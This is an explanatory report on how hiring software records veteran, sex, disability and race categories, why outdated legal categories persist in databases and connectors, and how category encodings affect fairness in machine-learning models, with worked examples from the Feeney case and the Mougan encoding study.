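Stijn Baert and Pieter Balcaen ran a similar experiment in Belgium, reported in *The Impact of Military Work Experience on Later Hiring Chances in the Civilian Labour Market* (2013). They sent employers pairs of comparable applications, one with military and one with civilian experience, and found no overall difference in hiring chances. An average can hide effects in opposite directions, and results from Belgium, which has a small army and few recent wars, may not apply to the United States.

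Reservists may face a separate problem, since the military can call them away from a civilian job. In *The Effect of Potential Activations on the Employment of Military Reservists* (2017), another experiment with invented US applicants, Theodore Figinski found that employers were less interested in people who still had reserve duties. A penalty of this kind would affect Denise, but an employer could not detect it by comparing protected veterans with everyone else, because she would be in the comparison group.

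US employment figures are consistent with Kleykamp's result on race but can't confirm it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in 2025, black and Hispanic veterans had lower unemployment rates than black and Hispanic nonveterans, while the difference was not statistically significant for white and Asian people. The military tests applicants and rejects many of them, so some of these veterans might have done better than average without serving. Kleykamp avoided this problem by writing the résumés herself.

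An analyst could reproduce one of Kleykamp's two findings from an applicant tracking system. Race has its own field, so the analyst can compare black veterans with black non-veterans if enough of both applied. The other finding depends on the veteran's military job, which has no field. Suppose an employer interviews 40 of 100 veterans from supply and repair units, 20 of 100 veterans from the infantry, and 30% of everyone else. The employer has then interviewed 60 of 200 veterans, also 30%, so the impact ratio is 1. An auditor would find no difference between veterans and others, although infantry veterans were half as likely to get an interview as the other veterans.

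### How a veteran filter selects by sex

A veteran code also contains information about sex, because most veterans are men. The best-known legal case on this overlap is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1979. For many state jobs, Massachusetts ranked any veteran who passed the examination above every non-veteran, whatever their scores. Veterans kept this advantage for life.

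Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, had worked for the state for 12 years. In 1971 she had the second-highest score in an examination for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners. The preference for veterans moved her down to sixth, behind five male veterans, and the job went to a veteran with a lower score. Two years later she had the third-highest score for another post but ranked behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had scored lower. At the time of the lawsuit, over 98% of the state's veterans were men. For many years, federal law had capped women's share of the armed forces at 2%.

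The Supreme Court upheld the preference by seven votes to two. It accepted that the law severely affected women's job opportunities, but held that the Constitution's equal protection guarantee forbids only intentional discrimination. Feeney had to show that legislators had chosen the policy at least partly "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. The majority also noted that the law disadvantaged many men who had never served. In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that when a law's effect on women is so large and easy to foresee, the state should have to prove that it didn't intend that effect.

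Women's share has risen a great deal since then. In November 2026, women were 12.4% of US veterans and 15.0% of veterans in the labour force, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Its counts can be used to calculate what would happen if a recruiter searched the whole labour force and kept only veterans.

| Civilian labour force, November 2026 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 6,934,000 | 1,228,000 |
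| Non-veterans | 81,383,000 | 78,745,000 |
| Share who pass a "veterans only" filter | 7.9% | 1.5% |
| Share who pass a "no veterans" filter | 92.1% | 98.5% |

The search selects 1.5% of women and 7.9% of men, an impact ratio for women of 0.20 from unrounded figures. That is a quarter of the 0.8 that Warden AI treated as acceptable. Women are 48% of the labour force but 15% of the search results. Counting only veterans of the wartime periods, who are closer to the legal classes, also gives 0.20. In Massachusetts at the time of Feeney, where women were less than 2% of veterans, the same filter applied to equal numbers of men and women would have had a ratio of about 0.02, so the imbalance is now about a tenth of what it was, though still very large.

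Rejecting all veterans affects the balance between the sexes much less than interviewing only veterans. Under that filter, 92.1% of men pass, compared with 98.5% of women, which gives men an impact ratio of 0.94. An auditor who checked only for sex discrimination would probably pass an employer that rejected every veteran, but would certainly question one that interviewed only veterans. The code and its correlation with sex are the same in both cases. The results differ because veterans are only about 5% of the labour force, so rejecting them changes the pool far less than rejecting everyone else.

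A preference worth a few points falls between these extremes. Under the federal 5-point rule, a non-veteran who outscores a veteran by more than 5 points still ranks higher, so the effect on women depends on how close the scores are. Feeney would have had a better chance under that rule than under the Massachusetts one, where the size of the gap didn't matter.

*Feeney* concerned a constitutional limit on governments, so private employers can't simply rely on it. Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, can require a private employer to justify a practice that screens out far more women than men, even if the employer didn't intend that effect. Title VII makes an exception for preferences that other laws give veterans. If a recruiter adds a veteran filter on their own initiative, no such law authorizes it unless the state has passed one.

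Contractors are not supposed to use answers from the federal questionnaire in such a filter. The U.S. Department of Labor says they must store the answers securely, apart from other personnel information, and limit access to staff who need them to comply with the contractor rules.

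## How official categories stay in software after they are out of date

The four legal classes behind Denise's veteran code differ from those contractors used in the 1990s. Congress has changed the list several times, and one class stayed in federal reporting rules for almost 12 years after Congress replaced it. Categories last this long because many people and programs come to depend on them.

An official category usually begins with a law that protects a group of workers. An agency writes a form with a fixed set of answers, and software vendors copy those answers into a schema, which specifies the fields in a database and the values that each field accepts. Other companies write programs, such as payroll systems and reporting tools, that read those fields. After a few years, analysts want new responses recorded in the old categories so they can compare one year with the next.

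Each step from law to form to software makes a category harder to change. While the category exists only in law, legislators can amend it. Once vendors have copied the form, every vendor has to update its schema, and every company whose programs read the field has to update those programs. Someone must also decide what to do with the answers already stored. No organisation controls all the copies, and a vendor that changes its list before the others will send its customers' programs values they can't process.

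### Replacing a sex field

New York University faced this problem when it let students change their gender identity in Albert, its student records system. Dozens or even hundreds of other systems exchange data with Albert every hour, according to New America, and most of them date from the 1960s.

Many older databases store sex as a Boolean, a value that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a programmer replaces a Boolean field named Sex with two text fields, LegalSex and GenderIdentity. Programs that read the Sex field will no longer find it. Keeping the old name wouldn't be enough, because a program written to handle 0 or 1 can't use the word "female".

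The Boolean once had a practical advantage because it needs one binary digit, while the letter M needs eight, and computer memory was expensive until the late 1990s. Memory is now cheap, but programs that expect a 0 or a 1 are still running. Old software makes such categories hard to change, but the university managed it, and Albert now separates legal sex from gender identity.

Greenhouse's gender codes are whole numbers, so its database could easily hold a fourth code. The difficulty would be in the connected programs, which may have rules for only the existing three.

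### How connectors spread a list of categories

Some companies sell connectors, which translate records from many hiring systems into one common format. Merge's *Eeocs*, a page from the company's older documentation, describes a shared demographic record for six systems: Fountain, Greenhouse, JazzHR, Jobvite, SAP SuccessFactors and Workday. To link six systems directly to ten other products, programmers would need 60 sets of conversion rules, one for each pair. With a shared record they need 16, one for each system and each product. But sharing the list also makes it harder to change, since a new value affects all ten products at once.

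Merge's three values for veteran status copy the answers on the federal questionnaire. A reporting tool that uses Merge would receive "not a protected veteran" as Denise's status from any of five systems. The sixth, Fountain, supplies only gender and race, so her veteran status field would be empty.

Merge's gender field accepts "non-binary" and "other" as well as "male", "female" and "decline to self-identify". Greenhouse's federal questionnaire gave Robin no non-binary option, and Robin declined to answer. Merge's longer list doesn't help Robin, because a connector can't restore a distinction that the original form didn't offer.

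Kombo's format labels the federal questions "EEO" and unofficial ones, such as those about gender identity, "DEMOGRAPHIC". Kombo tells developers to always display the federal questions when a job includes them, because employers depend on getting enough responses. A developer who follows that advice will keep showing these questions for as long as the employer's system supplies them, even if the law no longer requires them.

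### The Vietnam-era class

The contractor law is still named after a class of veteran that contractors no longer report separately. The Department of Labor's *Affirmative Action Obligations of Contractors and Subcontractors for Disabled Veterans* (1995) defined a "veteran of the Vietnam era" as someone who served on active duty for more than 180 days, any part of which fell between August 5, 1964 and May 7, 1975, and who was not dishonourably discharged. People released because of a service-connected disability did not have to meet the 180-day requirement.

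Under the original law, nobody would count as a Vietnam-era veteran after December 31, 1994. Congress repealed that limit in 1992, but the department didn't remove it from its regulation until January 5, 1995, so nobody qualified under the regulation's text for the first four days of that year.

The Jobs for Veterans Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 107-288*, 2002) gave contractors a new list of "covered veterans" that had no separate Vietnam-era class. The list applied only to contracts signed or modified from December 1, 2003. Older contracts kept the older classes, so the department used two reports at the same time, as a rule in the Federal Register (2008) explains. A third report later replaced both.

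| Report | Contracts | What the contractor counted |
|---|---|---|
| VETS-100 | $25,000 or more, signed before December 2003 | Special disabled veterans, Vietnam-era veterans, other wartime or campaign veterans, and veterans in their first year after discharge |
| VETS-100A | $100,000 or more, signed or modified from December 2003 | The classes in the 2002 Act, including veterans in their first three years after discharge |
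| VETS-4212, from 2015 | The same contracts as VETS-100A | All protected veterans together |

A company with both kinds of contract had to follow both sets of rules. Because it might have to count the same employees in two ways, its database still needed the Vietnam-era class, which Congress had dropped.

Congress deliberately caused part of this delay by leaving old contracts under the old terms. The department was also slow, publishing regulations for the second report in May 2008, more than five years after the Act. In November 2008 it added recently separated veterans to the regulations for the first report, eight years after Congress had protected them, although the form already asked about them. The department abolished the older rules as obsolete in October 2014, according to the Federal Register (2014).

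The single total in the new report cut the number of items contractors had to fill in from 82 to 42, according to the Department of Labor's *New rule streamlines reporting requirements on veterans' employment and hiring*. *Finally Some Good News*, from the law firm Constangy, gives the privacy of disabled veterans as another reason for the single total. The earlier reports listed each class by workplace and job category, which could identify someone in a small office.

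The simpler report made the old and new figures hard to compare. Suppose an employer had 10 veterans in the disabled class and 30 in the Vietnam-era class, including 6 who belonged to both. The old report would show 10 and 30, while the new one would show a total of 34 because it counts each veteran once. An analyst couldn't calculate the new total from the old figures alone, or the old figures from the new total.

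### Categories borrowed from the EEO-1 report

Agencies also copy categories from one another. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) describes the EEO-1 as an annual report to the EEOC in which employers count their staff by job category, sex, race and ethnicity. The VETS-100 took its job categories and its definition of a workplace from the EEO-1, so employers could classify each worker once for both reports.

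The copying also preserved old descriptions of work. The 2008 version of the veteran rules still listed telegraph operators and stenographers as clerical workers. It classified computer programmers as technicians, a category for jobs whose skills take about two years to learn after high school.

The rules protecting workers changed more than the EEO-1 report did. Executive Order 11246, issued in 1965, barred federal contractors from discriminating by race, creed, colour or national origin. Later orders added sex in 1967 and gender identity in 2014. From then on, a contractor covered by the order couldn't lawfully reject Robin for being non-binary. But the EEO-1 still counted staff by sex, so its totals couldn't show whether a contractor employed any non-binary people.

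The department's construction rules had a similar problem with race, because they treated "Asian and Pacific Islander" as one group, while Merge's list has a separate value for each. A contractor with data in Merge's format would have had to combine the two codes before comparing its workforce with the official goals. In 1978 the department also set a goal for women to work 6.9% of the hours in each construction trade, and it kept that figure until it rescinded the rules in 2026.

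A rule that borrows its categories from another rule can stop working when the other rule is revoked. Under Section 503, which protects disabled people who work for federal contractors, employers had to compare the share of disabled staff in each job group with a 7% goal. They had to use the same job groups as for Executive Order 11246. When President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, the comparison lost its basis. The Department of Labor's *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (2026) called it "unworkable". In 2025, some commenters on the draft suggested using the EEO-1 job categories instead. The department declined, and in July 2026 the EEOC proposed ending the EEO-1 too.

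### The contractor rules of August 2026

The Department of Labor issued three rules for federal contractors in August 2026. They affect each field in the federal questionnaire differently.

| Field | Change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | From September 21, 2026, contractors no longer have to ask, and the government's form is discontinued | The ban on discrimination and the duty to recruit disabled people |
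| Gender, race and ethnicity | From October 26, 2026, the rules under Executive Order 11246 no longer exist | Duties under other federal, state and local laws |
| Veteran status | The contract value at which the rules apply rises from $150,000 to $200,000 | The duty to ask, both before and after a job offer |

The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to ask applicants whether they are disabled. The department ended the disability question because it considers this ban to cover even questions that applicants can decline to answer. Opponents pointed out that EEOC guidance allowed the question for this purpose and that a federal appeals court had upheld the 2013 rule requiring it. The department replied that the court had deferred to the agency under a legal test that the Supreme Court has since abandoned, and had not examined how the two disability laws interact.

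Other opponents warned that discrimination would be harder to detect. In response, the department suggested that contractors review their job requirements and check that their application sites work with screen readers. Those checks can show whether a blind applicant can complete the form, but not whether an employer keeps rejecting blind applicants who do. The old data had gaps too. One commenter with a disability explained that many people whose disabilities are not obvious choose not to report them, partly for fear of stigma.

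Some commenters thought the same reasoning would threaten the veteran question, since "disabled veteran" is one of the protected classes. The department answered, persuasively, that a "yes" before an offer doesn't reveal a disability. Its defence of the question after an offer, when applicants can name their class, is weaker. It argues that a condition can be connected with military service without meeting the legal test for a disability, but someone who ticks "disabled veteran" has still told the employer about a disability in the ordinary sense of the word.

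CalChamber's *OFCCP Publishes Final Rules Changing Federal Contractor Obligations* confirms that contractors must keep collecting the veteran data, so Denise's code has the same legal basis as before.

The gender field still has uses, although one legal basis for it is gone. The rescinded rules required contractors to be able to identify the gender, race and ethnicity of every employee and, where possible, every applicant. Separate federal guidelines on hiring tests, which the department's action left in place, call for records by sex and race. Clark Hill's *Federal Contractors Gain Some Compliance Relief as DOL Eliminates EO 11246 Regulations* warns that states, cities and public authorities may have their own requirements.

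### What employers may do with the disability field

The department stopped requiring the disability question but did not forbid it, so the field can show what happens when a legal duty ends. The law firm Seyfarth advises contractors to stop collecting the data unless they have another lawful purpose. The National Organization on Disability's *What Employers Need to Know* argues that employers who keep collecting it will understand their workforce better. One commenter on the draft expected many contractors to continue.

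The department estimates that contractors will need an average of 10 hours each to remove the form and its data from their personnel software. The total cost for 29,904 parent companies would be about $23.3 million, or $780 each. The department also estimates that the former requirements cost contractors about $105 million a year, so the expense of removal is a poor reason to keep the field. But the removal estimate covers only the contractors' own systems and leaves out vendors, connectors and the makers of other products that read the field. It is also a forecast, so it does not show how many companies have removed the form or its data.

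According to the Department of Labor's *Voluntary Self‐Identification of Disability Form*, contractors had to use the government's wording and could change only a section for their own records. Now each employer that keeps asking about disability must write its own question. Two companies could therefore store "yes" as the answer to different questions, and the meaning of "yes" in a single company's records could change in September 2026.

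Employers who stop asking about disability can also misread their records. Suppose 60 applicants a year normally report a disability, spread evenly over the year, and an employer removes the question on September 21, 2026. Its total for 2026 will be about 43, which is 28% lower than usual, even if just as many disabled people applied.

### Keeping old and new categories apart

Database designers can prevent much of this confusion by storing, along with the current code, the applicant's original answer, the start and end dates of each list of categories, and the rule that converts one list into another. The record for a veteran who answered under the older classes might look like this.

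| Stored information | Example |
|---|---|
| Original answer | "Veteran of the Vietnam era" |
| Date of answer | March 3, 2005 |
| List of categories | Classes for contracts signed before December 2003 |
| Code for current reports | Protected veteran |
| Conversion rule | "Vietnam-era veteran" becomes "protected veteran"; written in 2015 |

Converting "Vietnam-era veteran" to "protected veteran" is safe because the dates of the Vietnam-era class match a war period that counts under the present law. The reverse would be wrong, since "protected veteran" also includes a naval clerk who served from 1995 to 1999. Old answers of "no" can also be unsafe to convert. Before the 2002 Act, someone who had left active duty two years earlier did not count as recently separated, but the Act extended the limit to three years. Converting that person's "no" directly to "not a protected veteran" could therefore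 be a mistake.

Keeping the original answer takes the least work of these measures, and Merge already offers a version of it. When an answer has no clear equivalent in Merge's list, Merge passes on the original value, and developers can request the original wording for any of the four attributes. A program that receives such a value must handle text that isn't on its list. The employer also stores more sensitive information, and an unusual answer in an applicant's own words may identify that person.

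Dated lists take more work, because every connected program has to read the date as well as the code. They can also miss a change in how officials interpret a category, such as the guidance that changed the naval clerk's correct answer, unless someone records changes in guidance too. Conversion rules need a person who understands both the law and the database, and one bad rule can corrupt thousands of records at once.

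Deleting a field that no longer has any purpose protects applicants best, because nobody can misuse or leak an answer that no longer exists. But the employer loses its history, including evidence that might support or refute a claim of discrimination. Contractors must also still keep certain records, so they can't always delete answers immediately. After a hiring system deletes a record, copies may survive in connected products. Merge can notify those products of the deletion, but its free service detects only some deletions, and full coverage costs extra.

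Lawmakers could also give each category an expiry date, as Congress did for the Vietnam-era class before repealing the date. That date would have ended the class whether or not its members still needed protection. A review date would be safer, because officials would have to decide whether to keep the category. Vendors could use the same date to check their own lists.

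## How categories become numbers in a model

Converting one list of categories into another often means merging several answers into one. A merged category can never reveal more about an outcome than the original answers did. Information theory, which measures how much one fact reveals about another, expresses this rule as an inequality:

I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

X is a person's original category, g is the rule that merges categories, and Y is an outcome, such as whether the person does well in a job. The mutual information, I(Y; X), is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Anyone who knows X can calculate g(X), so I(Y; g(X)) can't be greater than I(Y; X). It can be smaller because X usually can't be recovered from g(X). Merging loses no information about Y only if the merged categories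 all have the same chance of each outcome.

### What merging loses

Suppose a company hired 1,000 repair technicians and recorded which of them passed a skills test after a year. Half of the veterans among them had been military mechanics, and half had been military cooks.

| Technicians | Number | Passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 900 | 360 | 40% |
| Veterans who were mechanics | 50 | 30 | 60% |
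| Veterans who were cooks | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All veterans | 100 | 40 | 40% |

If the company stores only "veteran" or "civilian", the code carries no information about success, because both groups pass 40% of the time. A 40% chance of success has an uncertainty of 0.971 bits. With finer categories, learning that someone was a cook lowers this to 0.722 bits, while for the other groups it stays at 0.971 (a 60% chance is as uncertain as a 40% chance). The average over all 1,000 people is about 0.959 bits, so the finer categories carry about 0.012 bits of information about success.

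An average over everyone can make a loss of information look trivial even when it is large for a small group. Here the average loss is nearly negligible because 90% of the technicians are civilians, about whom the finer categories add almost no information. Among the veterans alone, the military job carries about 0.125 bits, ten times the average. A manager who relies on the merged code would underestimate each former mechanic's chance by 20 percentage points and overestimate each former cook's by the same amount.

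### Why analysts merge anyway

Splitting a group leaves fewer people in each part, so chance affects the results more. For a success rate p in a group of n people, the standard error, or typical size of a chance error, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. At a 40% success rate, it is about 1.6 percentage points for 900 people, 5 points for 100 and 7 points for 50.

In the company's data, the gap between mechanics and cooks is 40 points, which is far too large to be likely by chance. If the gap were smaller, an analyst might do better to merge the two groups. With 50 people in each group, separate estimates of their success rates each have a standard error of about 7 points. Merging the groups cuts this to 5 points but adds an error of half the true gap between them. The two methods are about equally accurate when the true gap is 10 points. Below that, the merged estimate is usually closer to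 the truth, even for the individual groups. With 500 people in each group, this threshold falls to about 3 points.

*ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for comparing fairness methods, merges the smaller race categories in US census data for this reason. But researchers often merge or discard far more than the sample requires. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined how 142 papers handled their data. Many used records from COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The COMPAS data have six race categories. Of 59 papers that explained their treatment of race well enough to reconstruct it, only one kept all six categories, 38 discarded the people in some categories, and 20 merged categories. Only two groups remained in 53 of the 59 papers.

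Small samples are one reason categories get merged, and the design of fairness methods is another. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) had to reduce each protected attribute to two groups, a majority and a minority, to run seven popular fairness methods on all 44 datasets they had collected. If men were the largest group in a company's gender data, this rule would put women, non-binary people and people who declined to answer into a single minority, so Denise and Robin would have the same gender code.

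Newer methods also divide people into fixed groups. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes models that learn from many different tables before anyone applies them to a particular one. During training, the software picks a random column to treat as the protected attribute. If the column contains quantities, such as ages, the software divides them into groups.

Merging categories can also make discrimination harder to notice. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) found that merging race categories can sharply lower the importance that SHAP, a popular explanation tool, assigns to race.

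### Numbering the categories

The simplest way to turn categories into features is integer encoding, which gives each category a whole number in a single column. Programmers also call it ordinal or label encoding. In the usual version, according to *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026), n categories become the numbers from 0 to n − 1.

Integer encoding can distort predictions because a model may treat the numbers as amounts. Suppose an employer has past data on equal numbers of men, women, and people who declined to answer the gender question. Their success rates were 30%, 18% and 30%, respectively. The employer fits a straight line, so the predicted success rate begins at a starting value and changes by a fixed amount with each step in the code.

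| Group | Actual rate | First code | Prediction | Second code | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30% | 0 | 26% | 0 | 32% |
| Women | 18% | 1 | 26% | 2 | 20% |
| Declined | 30% | 2 | 26% | 1 | 26% |

With the first numbering, the groups at the two ends have the same success rate, so the best-fitting line is flat and the model predicts the overall average, 26%, for everyone. With the second numbering, the rates are, in order, 30%, 30% and 18%, so the best-fitting line starts at 32% and falls by 6 points with each step.

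The people and their results are the same under both numberings. If women's lower rate came from past discrimination, the first numbering would, by luck, prevent the model from repeating it. The second would reproduce the full 12-point gap between men and women. It would also create a 6-point gap between men and people who declined, such as Robin, although those two groups had done equally well.

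Programs often number categories in the order they first appear in the data, so sorting the file differently could change the predictions without anyone having made a decision about gender.

Integers are better suited to categories with a natural order, such as levels of education. For example, *Statlog (German Credit Data)* is a well-known set of old bank records in the public UCI Machine Learning Repository. Strathclyde University produced an all-numeric version for algorithms that couldn't use categories, and coded several ordered attributes as integers. Even when categories are ordered, a straight-line model treats every step as equally large. In the US census codes for education, moving from first to second grade is one step, and so is moving from a bachelor's degree to a master's.

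Integer codes don't cause this distortion if the model never receives them. *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* (2024) used an older census dataset that coded race from 0 to 4, with Black as 0 and White as 3. The researchers left race out of the model's inputs, so the order of the codes could not affect predictions. For their fairness tests, however, they merged the five categories into two, with White and Asian or Pacific Islander people in one group and everyone else in the other. These tests would miss any difference in how the model treated White and Asian people.

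### One column for each category

One-hot encoding avoids the false order by giving each category its own column of zeros and ones. A man has a 1 in the "man" column and a 0 in the other two.

| Group | Man | Woman | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who declined | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model can now give each column its own weight. In the employer's data, the weights would be 30%, 18% and 30%, and each group's prediction would match its actual rate. Changing the order of the columns would have no effect. Statisticians often leave out one column, since a person with zeros in all the others must belong to the omitted category. This is called dummy encoding.

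Fairness researchers routinely use one-hot encoding. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), for example, used it for the standard models it compared with a new method. The sex column in its income data contained only "Male" and "Female", so the encoding kept those two categories and could not add a third.

The columns need not be mutually exclusive. Greenhouse's question set lets applicants mark more than one gender, and a programmer could record "woman" and "non-binary" as two 1s in the same row. Integer encoding would need a separate number for each combination, or seven numbers for three options. Separate columns are therefore one way to keep both answers from an applicant who would have to choose one in a single-answer field.

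The method becomes unwieldy with many categories. Facebook's 58 gender options would need 58 columns, most of them filled almost entirely with zeros, and rare categories would still have too few people for reliable weights. A model trained before an employer added "non-binary" to its form has no column for that answer. Unless a programmer retrains the model, the software has to reject the record or give Robin a row of zeros. With dummy encoding, that row would be identical to the row for the category the programmer left out, which might be "man".

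Decision trees often avoid the false order without one-hot encoding. A tree splits people into two groups at a chosen value, then splits those groups again. If men are coded as 0, women as 1 and people who declined to answer as 2, the tree can separate 0 from 1 and 2, then separate 1 from 2. After these two splits, each group has its own prediction, so the numbering no longer matters.

The tree needs enough splits to do this. If a programmer allowed only one split, the tree could separate the men, but it would have to predict 24%, midway between 18% and 30%, for both women and people who declined. If the categories were ordered men, declined, women, one split would be enough.

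*Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), a study of diabetes risk in a US health survey, is consistent with this account. Its main model combined many decision trees. The researchers tried integer encoding, one-hot encoding and target encoding, which the next part explains, and found only marginal differences in predictive performance. They did not compare fairness, so a small group could have fared differently under each encoding without changing the overall result much.

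### Replacing a category with its past results

Target encoding replaces each category with the average outcome of its members in past data. In the repair company's records, "mechanic" would become 0.6 and "cook" would become 0.2. The method needs only one column, however many categories there are, and the order of the numbers is meaningful. Programmers often use it for fields with hundreds of values, such as schools or postcodes.

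This method is unreliable for small categories. Suppose only two of the company's technicians had been military divers. "Diver" becomes 1 if both passed the test and 0 if both failed. Even if divers have the same 40% chance of passing as everyone else, one of these extremes will occur 52% of the time. With only one diver, the code would be that person's result. A model trained on the same records could then appear to predict that result perfectly, although the code would not help it predict the next diver's result.

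Smoothing reduces the problem by pulling small categories towards the overall average:

code = λ × (success rate in the category) + (1 − λ) × (overall success rate)

λ = n / (n + m)

Here n is the number of people in the category and m is a number the programmer chooses. This has the same effect as adding m imaginary people with average results to each category. For the two divers who passed, with m set to 10, λ is 2/12, or about 0.17. Their code is 0.17 × 100% plus 0.83 × 40%, which comes to 50%.

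| Category | People | Actual success rate | Code with m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divers, both passed | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Divers, both failed | 2 | 0% | 33% |
| Mechanics | 50 | 60% | 57% |
| Cooks | 50 | 20% | 23% |
| Civilians | 900 | 40% | 40% |

The formula changes the divers' code a great deal but not the civilians' code. It also handles a category missing from the past data. Because n is 0 for that category, its code is the overall average, so an applicant who chose a newly added "non-binary" option would start with a neutral number.

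Target encoding can also merge categories. In the earlier gender example, men and people who declined to answer would both become 0.30, and the model could no longer tell them apart. Merging them loses no information about average success, but it would matter if, for instance, experience predicted success better in one group than the other.

A more serious drawback is that target encoding builds past decisions into the data. If the outcome is whether an employer hired someone, and the employer used to reject women, the code for "woman" will be low. Removing the gender field doesn't fully solve this. Greenhouse and ADP say they keep gender out of scoring. But if a different product applied target encoding to college names, a women's college could get a low number for the same reason. Smoothing would correct the number only if few of the college's graduates had applied.

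### A test of encodings on court data

The most direct evidence on how encoding affects fairness comes from *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023), which compares one-hot encoding, target encoding and leaving the protected attribute out. On the main dataset, COMPAS, the models used 11 categorical attributes, including gender, ethnicity and marital status, to predict whether a defendant was in the low-risk category or one of the two higher ones.

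The researchers trained three kinds of model on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The first was logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into a probability. The second was a neural network, and the third combined many decision trees. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who has the outcome above a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

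They also used three measures of fairness. The easiest to apply to hiring is equal opportunity, which compares how often a model correctly identifies people in each group who really have the outcome. If a hiring model selected 80% of the capable men and 60% of the capable women, the gap would be 0.20.

Giving the models the defendants' ethnicity raised AUC by about 0.1 but made the results less fair, in some cases by a factor of ten. (The 2022 preprint by Mougan and colleagues puts the gain at between 0.04 and 0.8. The upper figure must be a misprint, since even a perfect model can beat guessing by only 0.5.)

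The researchers identify two causes of the unfairness. The first, which they call irreducible bias, comes from real differences between groups in the data, and collecting more data won't remove it. In the repair company example, suppose a model knows only a technician's category and selects everyone whose chance of success is above 50%. It will select all the former mechanics and none of the former cooks. The finer categories make the model more accurate, but it rejects the 10 cooks who would have passed. The second cause, reducible bias, comes from chance errors in small categories, such as the one with two divers. More data would reduce it.

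Mougan and colleagues then tested two ways to make target encoding less extreme. One was smoothing, with the smoothing parameter m set as high as a million. The other was adding random noise to the codes during training. A moderate amount of noise made the results considerably fairer with only a small loss of performance. With more noise, fairness stopped improving while performance kept falling.

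Smoothing worked for logistic regression and the neural network but had almost no effect on the decision trees, probably because a tree uses only the order of the codes. Smoothing moves the codes closer together but mostly leaves their order unchanged, so the tree can still make the same splits.

Overall performance fell only slightly as the researchers added noise, but some groups had larger losses. AUC fell slightly for African American defendants, who made up 44.4% of the data, and drastically for Asian and Native American defendants, two groups that each made up less than 1%. An employer who looked only at overall performance would not notice losses like these.

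### Joining two attributes

The same researchers combined ethnicity and marital status into a single attribute with 46 categories, such as "African-American Single", and looked for the largest equal-opportunity gap between married white defendants and any other group. The table gives the results for logistic regression.

| Treatment of the joined attribute | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| Left out of the model | 0.16 |
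| One-hot encoding | 0.26 |
| Target encoding | 0.26 |
| Target encoding with smoothing or noise | 0.16 |

When the researchers left an attribute out of the model and compared groups by that attribute alone, the largest gap was 0.015 for ethnicity and 0.08 for marital status. The gap rose to 0.16 when they compared groups by both attributes together. Encoding can't explain this rise, because the model had not received the joined attribute. Dividing people more finely can reveal differences that don't show up in broader groups. Adding the joined attribute to the model, with either one-hot or plain target encoding, raised the gap further, to 0.26.

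Some of the rise to 0.16 may be due to chance. With 46 categories, many contain few people, and the largest of many uncertain gaps usually exaggerates the true difference. If a group has 10 people with the outcome and the model correctly identifies about 70% of such people, the standard error for that group is about 0.14, so a gap of 0.16 would not be surprising even if the model treated everyone alike.

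In Mougan and colleagues' experiments, target encoding's advantage over one-hot encoding came from smoothing and noise, so their conclusion that one-hot encoding "consistently discriminates more than target encoding" is too broad. Without smoothing or noise, the two encodings produced the same gap for the joined attribute, and the team predicts from theory that they should behave very similarly. A programmer who uses smoothing or noise is choosing how much of the attribute the model can use. At the strongest settings, performance and fairness were often the same as when the attribute was left out, because nearly all the information in it had been removed.

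The evidence for hiring is indirect, because neither of the researchers' two datasets contained job applications. The second, in the preprint's appendix, was census data on whether Californians earned more than $50,000. There, adding race improved predictions less than adding ethnicity had in the court data, but still made the results substantially less fair. The researchers didn't test integer encoding, and they left the models at their default settings apart from the smoothing and noise. They note that encoding matters more when the protected attribute is closely related to the outcome. The sizes of the gaps probably won't carry over to hiring, but the problem with small categories should, since it follows from the arithmetic.

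### Military service in a census benchmark

Researchers often test fairness methods on public benchmarks, standard datasets that let them compare results. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced several built from US census surveys. In one, ACSEmployment, a model predicts whether an adult has a job. The national version for 2018 has 3.2 million records. The only codes for sex are 1 for male and 2 for female, so Robin would have to be recorded as one or the other. Military service has four codes for adults.

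| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Now on active duty | A serving soldier |
| 2 | On active duty in the past, but not now | The naval clerk of 1995 to 1999, and the Army mechanic of 1978 to 1982 |
| 3 | Active duty only for training in the Reserves or National Guard | Denise |
| 4 | Never served | Robin |

These codes separate Denise from Robin, which the federal hiring questionnaire does not. But they give the clerk and the mechanic the same code, although only the clerk is a protected veteran. No rule can convert either list into the other, because each groups together people whom the other separates.

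In their baseline models, Ding and colleagues treated all features as numbers and put them on a common scale. Rescaling doesn't remove the false order. A logistic regression has only one weight for military service, so with everything else equal, Denise's predicted chance of having a job must fall between the clerk's and Robin's. If reservists were more likely to have a job than either veterans or people who never served, the model could not represent that.

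Logistic regression was right 74.3% of the time on this benchmark, and a model built from decision trees was right 78.5% of the time. The encoding may explain some of the difference, but age probably explains more, because employment rises and then falls with age, and a single weight can't represent that pattern either.

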